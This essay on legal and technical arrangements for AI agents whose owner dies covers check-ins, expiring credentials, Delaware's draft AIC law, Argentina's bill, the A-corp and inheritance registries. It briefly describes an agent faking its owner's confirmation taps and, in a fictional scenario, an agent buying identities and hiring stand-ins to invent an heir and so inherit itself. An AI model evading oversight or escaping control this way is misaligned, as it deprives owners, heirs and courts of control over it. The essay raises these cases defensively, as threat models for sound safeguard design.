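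In larger organisations, several people may use agents through one shared account. Investigators can then identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identifier linked to a named owner.

A regular sign-of-life check limits how long an agent can run without anyone noticing that its owner has gone. Suppose Dana taps a button on her phone once a day, and the agent's purchasing key expires 72 hours after her last tap. After her death, the agent could take at most 450 outward actions before its purchases stopped, compared with 3,150 if it ran until the prepaid computing ended. A weekly tap with two days' grace would raise the maximum to 1,350. A shorter limit causes more false alarms, but these would do Dana little harm. If she went camping for four days without a signal, the agent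 would miss about one day of stock orders. The key must expire without the agent's help, and the phone must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent might tap the button for her.

Dana should also have the agent update a list of open commitments every day and save a copy where her brother can read it. The list would include customer orders, supplier orders and smaller promises. Each entry needs an amount, a due date and a link to the original message. Dana should occasionally compare the list with her bank and supplier records, because the agent may leave something out.

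Finally, Dana could set aside money for the handover. A reserve of $3,900 would cover the $800 for shipping, another month of computing at $900 and the $2,200 budgeted for seven hours of professional help. That is far less than the $15,500 a full appointment might cost. If the money stays in her account, her brother may have to wait for authority to spend it. A small trust with him as trustee avoids the delay, because his authority comes from the trust document and survives her death. Creditors might still challenge the transfer if she was already insolvent when she made it.

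### A one-page clause for Dana

The following points could form an addition to the hosting contract, signed by Dana, her brother and the host.

1. Dana confirms once a day, from a phone the agent cannot use, that she is still in charge.
2. If 72 hours pass without a confirmation, the host blocks purchases, price changes and new sales, and alerts her brother and her lawyer. The agent may keep booking shipments for paid orders and answering questions about them.
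3. Her brother takes control through his own login after the host has telephoned him on the number in the contract. If he does not respond within two days, her lawyer may take his place.
4. The successor may read the records, ship paid orders, and pause or stop the agent. The successor may not buy stock, sell the business, redirect incoming money or delete records.
5. The agent updates the list of commitments daily. The host keeps the last 30 copies, and keeps all logs for at least 90 days after a block.
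6. The trustee pays for shipping, computing and professional help from the $3,900 reserve, which the agent cannot reach.
7. Dana can take back control at any time. A court-appointed administrator replaces the successor as soon as the host has verified the order.
8. If nobody has shown legal authority over the business within 30 days of the block, the host cancels the agent's credentials and keeps a sealed copy of its files.

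The clause gives her brother access, but his authority over the business has to come from the will, power of attorney or operating agreement. The clause leaves out insolvency as a trigger because such a term is often unenforceable in bankruptcy. In variant C, point 7 would let the trustee take over.

A large cloud company may refuse to sign special terms for a customer who pays $900 a month. Dana could still get much of the same result herself with a payment key that expires, a card with a low limit, and a program that messages her brother when she misses a check. She would not have the host's promise to verify him and preserve the logs.

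### Delaware's draft law

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill dated 2 June, with no bill number or named sponsor. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a type of company with one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. Each trial could last up to 24 months.

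Applicants would have to prepare more thoroughly than most business owners do. They must show that the AIC will have enough capital and swear that they have the technical means to terminate the agent. They must also submit a wind-down plan for three situations: the test ends on schedule, the applicant leaves early, or officials suspend or revoke permission. For suspension or revocation, the plan must describe how the applicant would promptly stop the agent's unauthorised activity and fulfil or transfer its obligations to the people it has dealt with.

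In all three situations, the applicant is still there to carry out the plan. An applicant that has collapsed may have nobody left who can use the off switch. The capital rules work better in a collapse, because dissolution does not excuse the member from its duty to keep topping up the AIC's capital, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Whether they collect anything depends on what the member has left.

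The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chooses, could suspend a participant immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The official would need reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was, for example, breaking the law, harming residents or acting outside the approved purpose. Losing the member is not a separate ground. The participant could appeal to the sandbox committee but not to a court. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a slower procedure, in which officials would ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state.

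The provisions on losing the member are much less carefully drafted. An individual automatically stops being the member if they die, go bankrupt or have a guardian or conservator appointed. An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that rule. So Dana could not keep an AIC running by naming her brother as successor in the agreement. She could transfer it to him only while she was still its member, because a transfer takes effect only when the state files an amendment naming him. If she had a stroke and a judge appointed a conservator for her, the company would dissolve that day.

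The uniform LLC act allows 90 days to find a new member, but this draft allows none. The draft provides better for a missing AI manager, since the member has 30 days to choose a replacement and must run the company in the meantime.

The rule on death would have no direct effect for now, because only companies and other entities could join the sandbox. But an entity also stops being a member if it dissolves or goes bankrupt. If Dana's LLC owned the AIC, her death could lead to the LLC's dissolution and then the AIC's.

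Once the AIC has dissolved, the last member's legal representative "may" wind it up but does not have to. The Court of Chancery may also appoint a receiver for cause. Either could keep the business running for a reasonable time to preserve its value, so 40 prepaid orders could still go out. But until one of them acts, the draft requires no one to change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

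In July 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez still described the AIC as a proposal. The legislature's regular session had ended on 30 June, so a bill that had not passed would normally have to start again in the General Assembly that convenes in January 2027.

### Argentina's bill and the A-corp

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 corporations law. The bill would let AI agents or robots run a company with no human shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The bill was before Congress in early July.

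These requirements give creditors someone to sue, but that person may die or disappear. The promoter's estate might then owe the company's debts but have no power to direct the agent. Shareholders can elect new managers in an ordinary company, but a company without shareholders needs another way to replace its representative, and The Next Web's account mentions none. President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would give regulators a named structure to deal with. Such a structure would help a court find the company's property, but the court would still have to find someone to manage it.

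In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owners' identities are on record, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is public. The human owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic key that controls the company, and the manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid key or permission as the company's own act.

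If the owner died, creditors could still sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. That would be easier than having to look for a dead person's estate, as the unpaid suppliers of other agents must. Arbel and colleagues expect the risk of losing those assets to influence the AIs too, because they need money and computing power to pursue their goals.

However, an heir could own an A-corp without controlling it. Dana's brother might inherit hers and record himself as the owner while the AI manager kept the master key. A profitable A-corp could pay for its own computing and continue indefinitely. The registry would need a way to cancel the old key and issue a new one to an heir or administrator, preferably without needing the AI manager's cooperation.

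### A registry in which authority expires

Blycha and colleagues propose a legal register that deals more directly with an agent nobody is instructing. A contract in their system can require the agent to "call home" for instructions at set times. In their example, an agent calls five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody answers. An agent detached from its principal loses its authority when it goes too long without contact or its credential expires.

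Revoking an agent's credential also invalidates those of its registered subagents. A supplier's system that has not received notice of the revocation will still stop accepting the credential when it expires. If Dana's agent had a one-day credential that could be renewed only with her confirmation, the agent could take at most 150 outward actions after her last renewal before suppliers began to refuse it. Automatic renewal would remove this protection.

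Expiry also helps with apparent authority. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which an English court held a man liable for goods his wife had bought on credit after he became insane, because the trader had no notice of his condition. A supplier who could have checked an agent's credential and found it expired would have a weaker claim to have reasonably relied on the agent. Legislation would have to specify whether an entry in the register counts as notice to suppliers with no contract under the system.

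The design works only when the people dealing with an agent check the register. An unregistered copy running on someone's own computer could still trade with a supplier who didn't check. Expiry also doesn't choose a new principal, although the register could record one after a court or an heir had settled who it was. If every credential expired together, nobody could use the agent to ship Dana's 40 orders. Blycha and colleagues allow authority to be narrowed instead of fully revoked, which would suit her business better.

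### A fictional standard for inheriting agents

Hu and Fangting take the opposite approach in their imagined technical standard, which never leaves an agent without an owner. Each owner names an heir, who can claim the agent during a period that opens when a death registry confirms the owner's death. If the heir does not claim it, the community vote follows, with the commons as a last resort. The agent keeps trading throughout.

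The idea extends ERC-7878, an Ethereum blockchain proposal that lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and appoint executors. After someone announces the owner's death and a waiting period passes, the tokens go to the heir. An agent is harder to pass on because it can spend money and make promises during the wait.

Hu and Fangting tested their standard against possible attacks. In one scenario, a thief buys three false death attestations for about the price of a used car. The registry declares a living woman dead, her agents pass to a new owner the next day, and she finds out the day after that. An attacker could also suppress a true report of death and keep collecting what the agents earn. Worse, an automatic transfer on death could give someone a reason to kill the owner. Many legal systems bar a killer from inheriting, but a program that checks only for proof of death would still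 transfer the agents.

Several independent witnesses must confirm the owner's death and put up money that they could lose for lying. An owner who is still alive has time to object by proving it, and the transfer takes effect only after a delay. These added defences make theft harder, but they bring back the registrars, notaries and courts that the blockchain's designers had hoped to avoid.

An agent can defeat even the stronger version by inventing a human heir. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass biometric checks and opens a new wallet in the heir's name. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself. The paperwork is in order, but nobody can meet the new owner because that person does not exist.

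Since the scenarios are fiction, they show how such attacks could work but not how common they would be. A probate court has some protection that the standard lacks, because it can order an heir to appear, question them under oath and reverse a transfer obtained by fraud. An agent could hire someone to play the heir in court, but that person would risk prosecution.

False alarms also do much less harm if they only pause the agent. If someone wrongly reported Dana dead, she might lose a few days of sales under her own clause, but under the fictional standard she could lose the agent and everything in its wallet. A missed check-in should be enough to stop purchases, but a permanent transfer should require either a death certificate or a court order, and the owner should have time to object.

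### Stopping the agent and replacing the principal

The designs differ in whether they stop the agent, supply someone to direct it, or do both.

| Design | Does it stop the agent? | Does it supply a new principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's clause | Purchases stop after 72 hours; everything stops if nobody shows authority within 30 days of the block | Yes, with limited powers |
| Delaware draft | No; the company dissolves, but someone has to act on that | Only to wind up the company, and only if someone takes on the job |
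| Argentine bill | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| A-corp | No; it runs while it has money | Heirs become owners but may lack the key |
| Blycha registry | Yes, with anyone who checks the credential | No, but it can record one |
| Hu and Fangting's fictional standard | No | Yes, though the heir may be false |

### What a statute would need to add

A legislature could combine an automatic stop with a quick appointment without making the agent a legal person or giving it a guardian. The Delaware draft is a reasonable place to start. Its wind-down plan could cover the loss of the member as a fourth situation, and the company could have 30 days to find a new member, as it does to replace a missing AI manager. In the meantime, the agent would do only the tasks in the plan. A general statute for agents such as Dana's would need four more elements.

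A general law would have to say who can petition. The Delaware draft lets creditors, the Secretary of State and the attorney general ask a court to dissolve an AIC, but doesn't specify who can ask for a receiver to wind one up. A general law could let hosts and anyone adversely affected by the lack of management petition. It should also name a public office to petition when nobody else does. Otherwise, if a host can pause an agent for only five days, an orphaned agent would resume work when the pause ends.

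The court would also need deadlines, such as two business days to decide whether to appoint an interim administrator and two weeks to hold a full hearing. The pause would continue until the court decided. If Dana turned up in the meantime, she could end the pause by proving her identity to the host.

A standing panel of administrators, like those used in Chapter 7 bankruptcy, would save the court from searching for a suitable person each time. Members would agree to fixed rates, disclose conflicts of interest and share an engineer. Small estates could not pay for this on their own, so the state might charge hosts a levy. If a state has 100,000 registered agents, one in a thousand loses its principal each year, and each case costs $2,200, the levy would be $2.20 per agent per year.

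Finally, hosts would have to obey orders concerning the agent. The Delaware draft puts duties on the AIC's owner and on the firm that receives its legal papers, but none on the company whose computers run the agent. A statute could require hosts, model developers and payment companies to stop the agent, save its records and transfer control within 24 hours of verifying an order. It should protect them from liability when they follow an order that later proves mistaken, and fine them if they ignore a valid one. Enforcing this against a foreign host would be difficult unless the host had customers or property in the state.

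The main objection is that registration, levies and panels are excessive for software that orders replacement bicycle chains. A legislature could therefore limit the full scheme to agents that can spend or promise more than a set amount, perhaps $100,000. For agents below that limit, it could require only that hosts offer every customer a form for naming a successor and a purchasing key that expires.
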